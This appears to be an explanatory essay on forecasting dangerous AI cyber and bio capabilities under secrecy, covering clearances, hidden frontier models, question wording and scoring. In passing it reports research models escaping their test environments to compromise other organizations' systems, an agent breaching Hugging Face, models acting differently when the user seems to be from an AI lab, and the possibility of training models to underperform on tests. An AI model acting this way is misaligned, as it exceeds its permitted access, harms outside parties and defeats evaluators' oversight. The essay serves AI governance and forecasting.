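# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities under secrecy and compartmentalization

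## Who knows what about frontier AI, and what forecasters are asked

A dangerous AI capability is an ability, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, that would let an AI system or its user cause severe harm. Forecasters put probabilities on when AI systems will have such capabilities and who will be able to use them. Governments use these forecasts to decide when hospitals, power companies and armies should prepare. AI companies use them to decide how heavily to guard a model and whether to release it. But much of the best evidence is secret, and people who hold one piece of it are often not allowed to see the rest.

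Suppose a company has trained a model but not released it. In the company's internal hacking test, the model must break into a mock corporate network without human help. It succeeds in seven attempts out of ten, up from one for the previous model, and perhaps thirty employees know the result. In the same month, an intelligence agency learns from intercepted messages that a criminal group wants to get into the control systems of water companies but lacks people with the skill to do it. A minister has to decide whether to make the water companies replace old equipment this year, at great expense. The company's staff do not know what the criminals lack, and the agency's analysts do not know the test result. The minister gets a summary from each side, but each leaves out the detail that would have made the other alarming.

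In two cases in 2026, company staff knew about a model's cyber capabilities first, and everyone else learned what the company chose to tell them. In April, Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model can find very complex software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, which cuts the time hackers need to launch an attack. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) covered an OpenAI announcement on 1 September. OpenAI said its Astra model was the first to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety rules, and that it planned to limit the model's abilities in that area.

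Frontier models, such as Mythos and Astra, are among the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not they have been released. Companies usually have such models for a while before outsiders can use them. The capabilities of models that exist inside companies or governments but are not public are usually called the hidden frontier. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gave the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at the leading school mathematics contest but would not be released for months under the company's plans. Part of the delay is for testing, but companies also have a commercial reason to wait, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner while competitors lack it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them.

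### Clearances, compartments and company walls

Classified information is restricted by law to people the government has cleared. Clearing someone means investigating their past, finances and foreign ties, and then deciding to trust them with secrets up to a certain level. The United States uses three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), based on how much damage a leak would do. Clearance makes a person eligible to see a document, but under the need-to-know rule, whoever holds it must also judge that the person needs it for their work. Some secret information is further restricted to a compartment, which only named people with clearance can access. To gain access, a person must be added to the list by an official, attend a briefing and sign a secrecy agreement. Outsiders may not even know that the compartment exists.

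All this limits the damage that any one spy or careless talker can do. It also protects how an agency learned a fact, which is often more sensitive than the fact itself. In the minister's case, the criminals' plans may not be very secret, but a detailed account would reveal that somebody is reading their messages. So the agency removes some of the detail a forecaster would want before it sends the report.

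AI companies do much the same with proprietary information, which they keep to themselves through contracts, trade-secret law or internal rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI employees can access only the projects they are specifically cleared for, a practice staff call "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Some staff found this almost unworkable. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the arrangement.

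Outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement with a company adopt similar habits. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, gives every nonpublic model a codename ("playful-panda" is its example). Its staff use the codename even when both speakers know which model they mean, and they log slips and near-misses (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

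A government can prosecute someone who leaks classified information, and only officials with the authority to declassify it can release it. A company mostly fires or sues leakers, and its managers can publish a test result whenever they like. Access under one system does not carry over to the other. A Top Secret clearance does not get an analyst into OpenAI's tents, and an engineer with full access to a model has no right to read an agency's intercepts. AI Frontiers suggested that requiring clearances for key staff might be appropriate at companies whose models bear on national security, which would give at least a few people access to both kinds of secrets.

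### Four groups of knowers

Roughly, knowledge of frontier AI in 2026 divides like this:

| Group | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Company teams | The model itself, raw test results, how staff use it, plans for the next one | Rivals' hidden models, intelligence about attackers, the government's classified tests |
| Government testers and agencies | Models that companies offer them, classified tests, intelligence about attackers and foreign programmes | Models that companies keep back, most plans for future training |
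| Outside evaluators | Selected models and documents, under a confidentiality agreement | Intelligence, and whatever the company withholds |
| The public | Released models, companies' published test reports, news and leaks | Hidden models, redacted passages, the rules of government testing |

Employees of an AI company may not know what its model can do, because staff are divided into "tents" that restrict access to information, and because the tests can be weak. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 opinion piece, quotes an independent analysis of o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. The analyst could not tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice tests whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Test results may also depend on who appears to be using the model. *Can independent AI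 auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Employees who test a model may therefore see slightly different behavior than a criminal would.

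US officials gained a formal role in assessing frontier AI in June 2026, when President Trump told agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking capabilities (Executive Order 14409, White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company can know its model's score on every test it has written without knowing the official threshold. Companies choose whether to give the government early access, since the order rules out any licensing requirement. The order also gives some companies outside the AI industry early access, by having developers and officials together choose "trusted partners" to receive models before general release. The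 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

None of this existed in August 2025, when AI Frontiers described policymakers as "flying blind". Officials now have some ways to assess models, at least those that companies volunteer. It is less clear what they can do about a worrying result. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argued in April 2026 that outside testing achieves little if the company has no obligation to listen to the testers. Information is also divided within governments, so the official who reads a benchmark result may not have access to the compartment that holds the intercepts.

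Outside evaluators can see a good deal of what AI companies keep private. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the text a model generates on its way to an answer). They also supplied unpublished information on capabilities, internal use and the pace of progress. The companies had no veto over the final report, but they could redact nonpublic information about themselves. Any of them could also have withdrawn without public disclosure before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began and dropped out. METR acknowledged that it left out some unflattering claims where the evidence was not solid and the point mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between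 companies, which would have helped forecasters because the companies' order and the distance between them are good evidence of when the next capability will arrive.

The gap between what evaluators and the public know varies from case to case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report. The answers may have been more useful than the passages. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents help an auditor no more than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also wants audit teams to have a counterpart for every role on the development team, which few outside groups could afford.

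The public relies on what companies release and choose to write about it. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer. In 2026, the public could not read the government's testing rules either. The White House finalized its voluntary framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The big companies have read it, but open-source developers largely missed the preview, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but officials then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration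 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As a result, outside forecasters cannot say precisely what a "covered frontier model" is, so they cannot sensibly predict when the next one will arrive.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

AI companies have good reasons to restrict access to their models and internal information. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the capability without paying for the training. AI Frontiers argued that a foreign state would most want to steal internal models, because stealing a released one would leave it months behind. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and in July 2025 a staffer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's company xAI.

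Knowledge about a model can do damage even when the model stays with its developer, because attackers who learn that an attack is possible know where to look. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues for more openness but acknowledges that hiding a model's abilities gives some protection. It compares a dangerous capability to a newly found software flaw, which a responsible researcher does not announce on the day of discovery.

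Most choices in this field involve a tradeoff between protecting information and having enough people who can judge it and check one another. Suppose a thousand people could competently read the invented company's hacking result, but only thirty have seen it. All thirty work for the company that built the model, and several of them designed the test. If the mock network contains a weakness that real networks lack, the result of seven out of ten is much weaker evidence than it seems, and the other 970 people have no chance to notice the problem.

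Thorsten Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* in August 2026, argued that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but observed that nobody outside them could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, which Holz directs, and at other institutions had faced this problem that spring when they wanted to investigate Mythos. The model was not public, so they had to commission tests from the companies, according to the Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026).

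"No way to discover" may be slightly too strong, since the victim of a break-in may notice it. But a victim sees only its own end of the attack, not the model's instructions or how many other runs tried the same thing. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank cep, observed that everything the public knows about how an OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, depends on two companies' willingness to disclose it. It contrasted this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

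Holz's pattern arises because the case for restricting a finding is stronger when the finding is more dangerous, which makes more dangerous findings harder to check. In the same summer, by contrast, an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check independently. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compared the two cases, called the growing gap between what AI can do and what people can check "verification asymmetry", and proposed public, standardized tests as the remedy.

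Public tests would help, but a developer who has seen a test can train a model to score well on it, or to score badly if it measures dangerous capabilities. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that the model's owner and the evaluator each have secrets to keep from the other, and finds that existing methods protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly. Some secrecy would therefore remain even if every company wanted to be open.

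### Three questions that sound alike

The minister asks the advisers, "Can AI break into our water companies?" The question could mean at least three things, and people who argue about AI risk often switch between them.

A forecasting question could be about the present, such as what a company's hidden model can do now. The answer already exists, and the company could find most of it with more testing. A forecaster without access is guessing at something that other people know or could find out within a week.

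The question could also be when any model anywhere, released or not, will first be able to get into a typical water company's network unaided. If no model can do it yet, nobody knows the date, including the AI company. The evidence is the trend in test scores, the size of planned training runs and what research teams are trying.

The minister is most likely asking when people who would do harm will be able to use it. That depends on whether the company releases the model, how well its safeguards hold, whether someone steals it, whether a rival publishes something similar for anyone to download, and how much skill attackers still need. An intelligence agency may know more about this than the best engineer at the company.

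The dates can be far apart. Anthropic had Mythos by April 2026 at the latest, and the public still could not use it at the end of May. OpenAI announced Astra's hacking ability together with a plan to limit it. Counting from the release date is also unsafe, because a thief or a rogue employee can misuse an unreleased model, as METR stressed. In the incidents that Holz described, the models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, without a malicious user. For harm of that kind, the relevant date is when the capability first exists.

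The wording of a question can cause a lot of confusion, as some invented numbers show. An adviser might think there is a 60% chance that the hidden model can already do the job, a 75% chance that some model somewhere will be able to by the end of the year, and a 15% chance that criminals will have the use of one by then. These estimates are consistent. Neither the first nor the third can exceed the second, because a model that can do the job today will still count at the end of the year, and criminals cannot use a capability that does not exist. Yet if one adviser tells the minister 75% and another says 15%, they will seem to disagree, even though they may agree on all three estimates. In *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, the British defence think tank RUSI reports that participants in a discussion counted the lack of shared definitions among the field's problems.

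### Probabilities and how to score them

A probability forecast is the probability, given as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage, that an event will happen by a stated date. After the question closes, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Forecasters call this decision the resolution.

A single forecast of 70% can't be judged right or wrong by its outcome, but a long run of forecasts can be checked for calibration. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Measuring this takes many questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% on ten unrelated questions, there is still about a 15% chance that five or fewer of the events happen. Forecasters tend to have few questions on secret subjects, so luck is hard to rule out.

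The Brier score measures accuracy question by question. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Averaged over many questions, a lower score is better. For a forecast of 70%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens. (Some studies also add the squared gap for the event's not happening, which doubles all these figures.)

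Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes the chance is q and states p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). They control only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. A person who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21. If they say 90% to get the minister's attention, they expect a worse score of 0.25, the same as if they had said 50%.

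Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If ten of twenty events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A second forecaster gives ten of the events an 80% chance, of which eight happen, and the other ten a 20% chance, of which two happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16, because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones. If restricted evidence is useful enough to justify granting access, forecasters who have it should show a similar advantage over those who don't.

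Two main methods combine a group's judgments into a single number. One is the prediction poll, in which people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them, most simply by averaging. If five forecasters say 50%, 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%, the average is 66%.

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. A share that pays a dollar and trades at 66 cents implies a chance of about 66%. Traders who think the true chance is higher buy shares, which pushes the price up. US intelligence agencies ran such a market for their own staff, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), on a classified network from 2010 to 2020.

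## Writing questions that can be scored without revealing secrets

The question "Could AI help a novice attack the power grid?" is too vague to score. Two forecasters might both answer 20%, one picturing a teenager who gets into an office computer at a power company and the other picturing a week-long blackout. If a teenager gets in but the power stays on, they will disagree about whether that counts as an attack.

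Turning a worry about a dangerous capability into a forecasting question takes six decisions. The writer chooses the capability (say, taking control of the equipment that switches power on and off), a test that would show it, a threshold for passing the test, and a date. The writer also specifies in advance whether the question covers unreleased frontier models or only released ones, and who will resolve it.

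The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, uses the clairvoyance test to check whether a question is clear enough. A question passes if someone who can see the future could answer it without asking what you meant. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who suggest forecasting questions, gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a failure. A clairvoyant would still have to ask whether "decline" refers to the country's army, economy or alliances.

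Many real questions are clear in some parts and vague in others. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, includes a question close to the minister's worry: whether, before 2025, an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country would be "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack". The sum, the countries and the date are fairly clear. The quoted phrase leaves unclear how many people have to blame AI, and whether an attack counts if human hackers used a chatbot to write their emails.

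Anyone writing a question about secret matters also needs to check whether the person resolving it will be allowed to see the answer, because an ordinary adjudicator, unlike a clairvoyant, can't see classified test results.

### How a classified market worded its questions

The intelligence agencies' prediction market, the ICPM, is the best published model for writing such questions. Researchers took forecasts written in ordinary prose from 41 analysis reports from 2012 to 2014 and turned them into questions for the market. The reports are secret, so the researchers showed the method with a made-up example. In it, analysts have "moderate confidence" that Country X will be more at risk of "widespread internal violence", and cannot rule out that members of one group will confront another group's militia.

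From this, the researchers wrote a question about whether the two groups would have a "lethal confrontation" before 1 January 2014. They defined the term as at least 100 deaths within one week, specified who belonged to each group, and gave the time zone in which the last day ended. The organisation behind each report then had people who did not trade in the market review the wording, and most of their edits made vague terms more precise.

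An administrator resolved the questions using BBC News, Reuters or The Economist's website, or at least two independent reports. The administrator could also use weaker sources such as Wikipedia, unless they contradicted those outlets or several classified reports. In a serious dispute, the administrator could ask outside experts or declare the question void. Ordinary news could therefore settle a question about a sensitive subject, while classified reports could help prevent a wrong answer.

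Even this model question is inconsistent. The short version of the Country X question requires at least ten deaths on each side, but the longer resolution text omits this requirement. If one group massacred a hundred members of the other and lost nobody, the question would resolve differently under the two texts.

Of the 99 questions in the final set, 71 had precise wording and resolution rules. The other 28 kept the reports' loose language ("Will elements of Group 1 seek to confront Group 2's militia?") and had no rules, but the administrators resolved all of them using their discretion. They gave up on two other questions, which seem to have been precisely worded.

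So loose wording can work if forecasters trust the person who decides. It is still risky, because one administrator's confident answer may not be another's. Experienced analysts who read the original reports often disagreed about what they meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities they took from the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. (The market's own forecasts were more accurate than these readings for both kinds of question.)

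### Where secrecy gets in the way

Asking a question can give a secret away. Suppose the agency that intercepted the criminals' messages asks a thousand forecasters whether that group will get into a particular make of water-pump controller by June. The forecasters then know whom the agency is watching and what the group wants. Many questions carry no such risk. Britain's interest in whether China will invade Taiwan is no secret, for example, and The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes a British government tournament in which spies, diplomats and police officers forecast whether an invasion will happen by a certain date.

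For a more sensitive subject, the agency can publish a proxy, a question about something related that reveals less, such as whether any criminal group will disrupt any water company's controls in 2027. It can also split the subject into sub-questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for writing sub-questions that colleagues can answer without knowing the main question. Those instructions are meant to make the sub-questions clear, but the same method suits need-to-know rules, since a forecaster can work on one sub-question without learning its purpose. Anyone who sees all the sub-questions may still guess the subject. The agency could hide them among unrelated questions, but that would waste some of its forecasters' time.

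An agency can use a paired restricted question to turn a proxy forecast into the forecast it wants. Suppose the public crowd gives the water-company proxy a 40% chance. A few cleared analysts judge that the event they care about has a 50% chance if the proxy comes true and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Their forecast for the restricted question is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%. The weak point is the analysts' 50% and 5% estimates, which are also judgments. Only one of them can be tested, depending on whether the proxy comes true.

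Sometimes the outcome stays secret as well. If a foreign service breaks into a power company and the government keeps quiet, a public adjudicator will wrongly record that nothing happened. A cleared adjudicator can get this right, but may be unable to tell the forecasters, because a bare "yes" would confirm the break-in. They then learn nothing from their mistakes and have to take the adjudicator's honesty on trust. (Sealing the forecasts until the secret has lost its value helps with this, but slowly.)

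Voiding questions whose outcomes stay secret can distort a forecaster's record, even though it seems cautious. If a forecaster gives each of twenty attacks a 40% chance and eight happen, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if four of those eight stay secret and the administrator voids those questions, the record shows four attacks out of sixteen, or 25%, and the forecaster appears to have overestimated the risk.

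AI adds another problem, because the company often controls the test and can postpone it, change it or withhold the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero on how well it defined its risk thresholds in numbers. The developer had said that no fixed set of metrics would be good enough with current tests, so it decided by "expert deliberation". That is a fair point about the tests, but it means that a forecaster who predicts when the developer will cross its own threshold is partly predicting what its experts will decide. The assessors wanted the company to publish the thresholds it was actually using, even if they were conservative, and improve them later.

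Naming a company's threshold in a question is risky because thresholds differ a lot between developers and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). It is better to name a particular test, its version, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use, and to have an outsider run the test. The version matters because a score of 70% might mean something else by the time the question closes. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public record, found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale and that testing procedures changed over time.

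Specifying the test also has drawbacks. The test can become outdated, developers can train their models on it, and an outside tester needs access that the company may refuse. The question therefore needs a rule for when no result appears. Counting a missing result as a "no" would confuse a model that failed with one that nobody tested. A third possible outcome, "no qualifying test", would separate these cases. Three of the 99 ICPM questions already had three possible outcomes.

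A model may have a capability for months before anyone tests for it, so "Will a test show it by June?" and "Will it exist by June?" are different questions, and the first can never have the higher probability. The test question is easy to resolve, but the result depends partly on how hard people are looking. Whether the capability exists is closer to what a minister needs to know, but a test that finds nothing can't settle it, because the testers may have used the model badly. One workable solution is for testers to keep the models that existed in June and retest them with better methods over the following year before resolving the existence question. A "no" then means that another year of testing found nothing, which is weaker than proof but much better than a guess made in June. The drawback is that forecasters wait an extra year for their scores.

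### The power-grid worry as five questions

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that AI companies can adapt, describes a scenario close to the minister's worry, in which an AI system scouts a power grid's networks and attacks several substations at once, causing outages of more than a week in major population centres. The template's danger threshold for hacking is easier to measure. A model reaches it when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

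That threshold doesn't fit the minister's worry very well, because it measures what a model can do alone and the minister asked about a novice with a model's help. METR also cautions that benchmark scores don't map clearly to real-world harm. As a forecasting question, the threshold is out of date because the answer is probably already yes now that Mythos and Astra exist, so forecasters would learn little by working on it.

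Suppose government testers instead build a replica of a substation's control network. They recruit people with no training in security or engineering, give half the AI model and the other half only a search engine, and allow everyone 40 hours. A novice succeeds by opening the replica's circuit breakers. The model passes if at least 30% of the people using it succeed and their success rate is at least 20 percentage points higher than the search-engine group's. All five of these invented questions close on 31 December 2027.

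| Name | Question | Who resolves it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does any model exist, released or not, that would pass the novice trial? | A cleared panel, at the end of 2028, from every trial run by then on models that existed at the end of 2027 |
| Demonstration | Has a trial run under these rules shown a model passing? | The same panel, in January 2028, with "no qualifying trial" as a third outcome |
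| Public proxy | Has an evaluator independent of the developer published a result in which a model, working alone, took over a simulated substation in at least five of ten attempts? | A named outsider, from the publication |
| Access | Can anyone download a model that has such a published result? | The same outsider |
| Harm | Has a cyberattack in a G20 country cut power to at least 100,000 customers for 24 hours, with official investigators finding that the attackers used an AI model to break in? | The outsider from published findings, and the cleared panel from secret ones |

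The government can publish the proxy, access and harm questions for anyone to forecast. Forecasters can answer them without knowing about the novice trial. The government would restrict the details of the replica, because a list of its built-in weaknesses might help a real attacker.

Suppose the forecasts are 55% for existence, 30% for demonstration, 45% for the proxy, 15% for access and 1% for harm. The 25-point gap between existence and demonstration is the chance that such a model exists at the end of 2027 without any trial having shown it. The minister can reduce that gap by paying for more trials. A sudden rise in the proxy forecast would also give the cleared panel a reason to revisit its estimates, without anyone telling the public crowd a secret.

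The harm question is still ambiguous, because investigators may disagree about whether attackers who asked a model two questions "used" it to break in. The question writer could require logs of the conversation, but attackers rarely leave logs that police can find, so the question would resolve "no" after attacks in which AI mattered a great deal.

### Forecasts that AI companies owe the EU

Some AI companies have already agreed to make forecasts of this kind. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to estimate when they will reach higher levels of risk. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool, drafted by independent experts, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

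A company that signs divides each major risk, such as hacking or biological weapons, into tiers. It must normally define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that its models have not reached. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. This date doesn't depend on whether the company plans to sell the model, so the forecast also covers unreleased models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies. The company must also explain its reasoning, assumptions and uncertainties.

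METR's template has a blank form for forecasting when a company will reach a capability tier, with spaces for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If a company filled these in as 3, 9 and 30 months, it would be giving a 10% chance of reaching the tier within three months, a 50% chance within nine, and a 90% chance within thirty. Anyone with access to the form could score it as three yes-or-no forecasts. If the company reached the tier after two months, its 10% forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor, since the worst possible score is 1.

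Few people will have that access. The company must show the EU's AI Office its full safety framework, which contains the estimate, within five business days of approving it or any update. Confidentiality rules in the AI Act cover what the office receives. The public gets at most a summary, which the company must publish only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, and the expected date of its next big advance is an obvious candidate.

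A more basic weakness of the forecasts is that each company writes its own question, runs the test and reports the answer. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the Commission's taskforce of companies has discussed combining their estimates into a view of the whole industry. But if one company's next tier is "helps a novice" and another's is "replaces an expert", the average of their dates isn't a forecast of when either will be reached. The companies would first have to agree on a shared tier.

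The code also includes a yearly review of each framework, which covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The review doesn't explicitly include checking last year's estimate against what happened, but the AI Office will hold each company's successive estimates, so it could check them itself.

### Easy to score or worth asking

Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* distinguishes ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, which are clear but miss what the asker wanted to know. Fixing ambiguity often introduces misalignment. For example, the ICPM-style question about Country X is clear, but it resolves "no" if 99 people die in a week, which nobody living there would consider peaceful.

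In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much a question matters. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. They then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction. A question's value of information depends on both, so a question about an event that would change the forecast greatly but almost certainly won't happen has little value.

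For example, suppose a minister puts the chance of a serious AI attack at 15%. One event has a 40% chance of happening and would raise that estimate to 30%, while its absence would lower it to 5%. Learning whether it happened would shift the estimate by 12 points on average. Another event would raise the estimate to 80% but has only a 1% chance of happening, so learning whether it happened would shift the estimate by about 1.3 points on average.

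On a standardized measure of this kind, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. The popular set included a well-known bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, which the forecasters expected would barely change their views about extinction. The result is encouraging, but it rests on quick guesses by eight people about how they would change their minds, and we won't know whether they do until at least 2030. The method is also expensive. An agency copying it under secrecy would need experts with clearances for both the interviews and the forecasting.

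One of their questions suggests that a question can sometimes be both clear and important. It turns the fear that AI systems will take over a country's administration into a list of measurable events, such as AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for more than a year. The question is long and a bit awkward, but a clairvoyant could probably answer it.

Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score even when the questions are well worded. If the true chance of the power-grid attack is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% expects a Brier score of 0.0099 and one who says 3% expects 0.0103. The second forecaster overstates the danger threefold, but the difference in scores is too small to detect with any realistic number of questions. The harm question is still worth asking, but the minister will have to judge the forecasters mainly by their scores on the other questions.

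Mengesha and colleagues would rather governments relied less on forecasts and built up responses that would help in many different AI crises. But their approach also has officials revisit the plan when events pass signposts agreed in advance. Those signposts must be written as carefully as forecasting questions, because officials who can't agree on whether events have passed one will not act on it.

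## Building a baseline from public evidence

An adviser who is about to read a classified file on AI hacking should first write down a probability based only on public evidence. If the adviser writes 40% and raises the estimate to 45% after reading the file, the minister might ask whether it is worth clearing more people to read the file. A rise to 80% would make a much stronger case for clearing them. Without the first number, it would be hard to tell these cases apart, because people who know a secret find it hard to work out what they would have thought without it.

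### Extending a trend to the hidden frontier

Most public baselines start from test scores. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Forecasts that extend the trend assume that the doubling will continue at one of these rates.

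The trend mostly tracks models that outsiders can use, so a forecast of the best unreleased models has to correct for the lag between a model's existence and its release. If a measure doubles every d months and companies hold their models back for L months, the best unreleased model scores 2^(L/d) times as high as the best public one. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, that factor is 1.6 for a three-month lag and 4.3 for a nine-month lag. With the older estimate of seven months, the factors are only 1.3 and 2.4.

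The same correction changes the probability that a capability exists by a given date. In an invented example, an analyst uses a trend line to predict that the first released model will pass a certain hacking test at the end of March 2028, with a standard deviation of six months. The analyst wants to know whether any model, released or not, could pass by the end of 2027.

| Assumed lag | Hidden model ahead by a factor of | Chance that a model which could pass exists by the end of 2027 |
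|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 31% |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 50% |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 69% |
| 9 months | 4.3 | 84% |

Two analysts who agree about the public trend will give the minister very different numbers if one ignores the lag and the other assumes it is nine months. An analyst who thinks lags of three, six and nine months are equally likely would forecast about 68%, the average of the last three rows. To forecast when criminals can download such a model, the analyst has to add time to the trend instead of subtracting it.

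Many tests report a percentage, which can't keep doubling, so it is better to extrapolate the odds (successes per failure). On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the best score rose from 35% to 82% over 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. The odds rose from 0.54 to about 4.6, doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if the best public model scores 60% on a similar test, a hidden model three months ahead would score about 72%, and one nine months ahead about 88%. These estimates are rough because the trend is based on only two points.

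### How long companies hold models back

The evidence on the lag comes from a handful of cases. Buck and Anders say in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, and kept the advance behind its o1 model secret for about ten. They count the ten months from November 2023, by which time an early version called Q* existed, to the release in September 2024. The GPT-4 figure has some outside confirmation, since OpenAI began recruiting external experts to probe the model in August 2022, about seven months before launch, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

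Another case is the mathematics-olympiad model that OpenAI planned in 2025 to hold back for months. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that a capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced.

The lag in the 2026 cases is harder to summarize with one number. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview one month after its staff began using the model, according to Buck and Anders, but had no plan to release it at that point. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but give only trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities at first, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The same model can therefore have a longer lag for breaking into networks than for writing emails.

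These figures don't all measure the same lag. The GPT-4 figure starts at the end of the main training, when a model may not yet be able to do everything the finished product can. Kokotajlo's range ends with an announcement, and the o1 figure ends with a release. A forecaster should choose the lag that matches the data in the trend line. The right correction may be a month or two if the trend line includes test results that companies publish for unreleased models, as Anthropic did for Mythos, but it should be longer if the trend line includes only released models.

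The average lag is also biased downwards, because outsiders can measure a lag only after the company has released or announced the model. A model that a company uses privately for two years and then deletes never enters the average.

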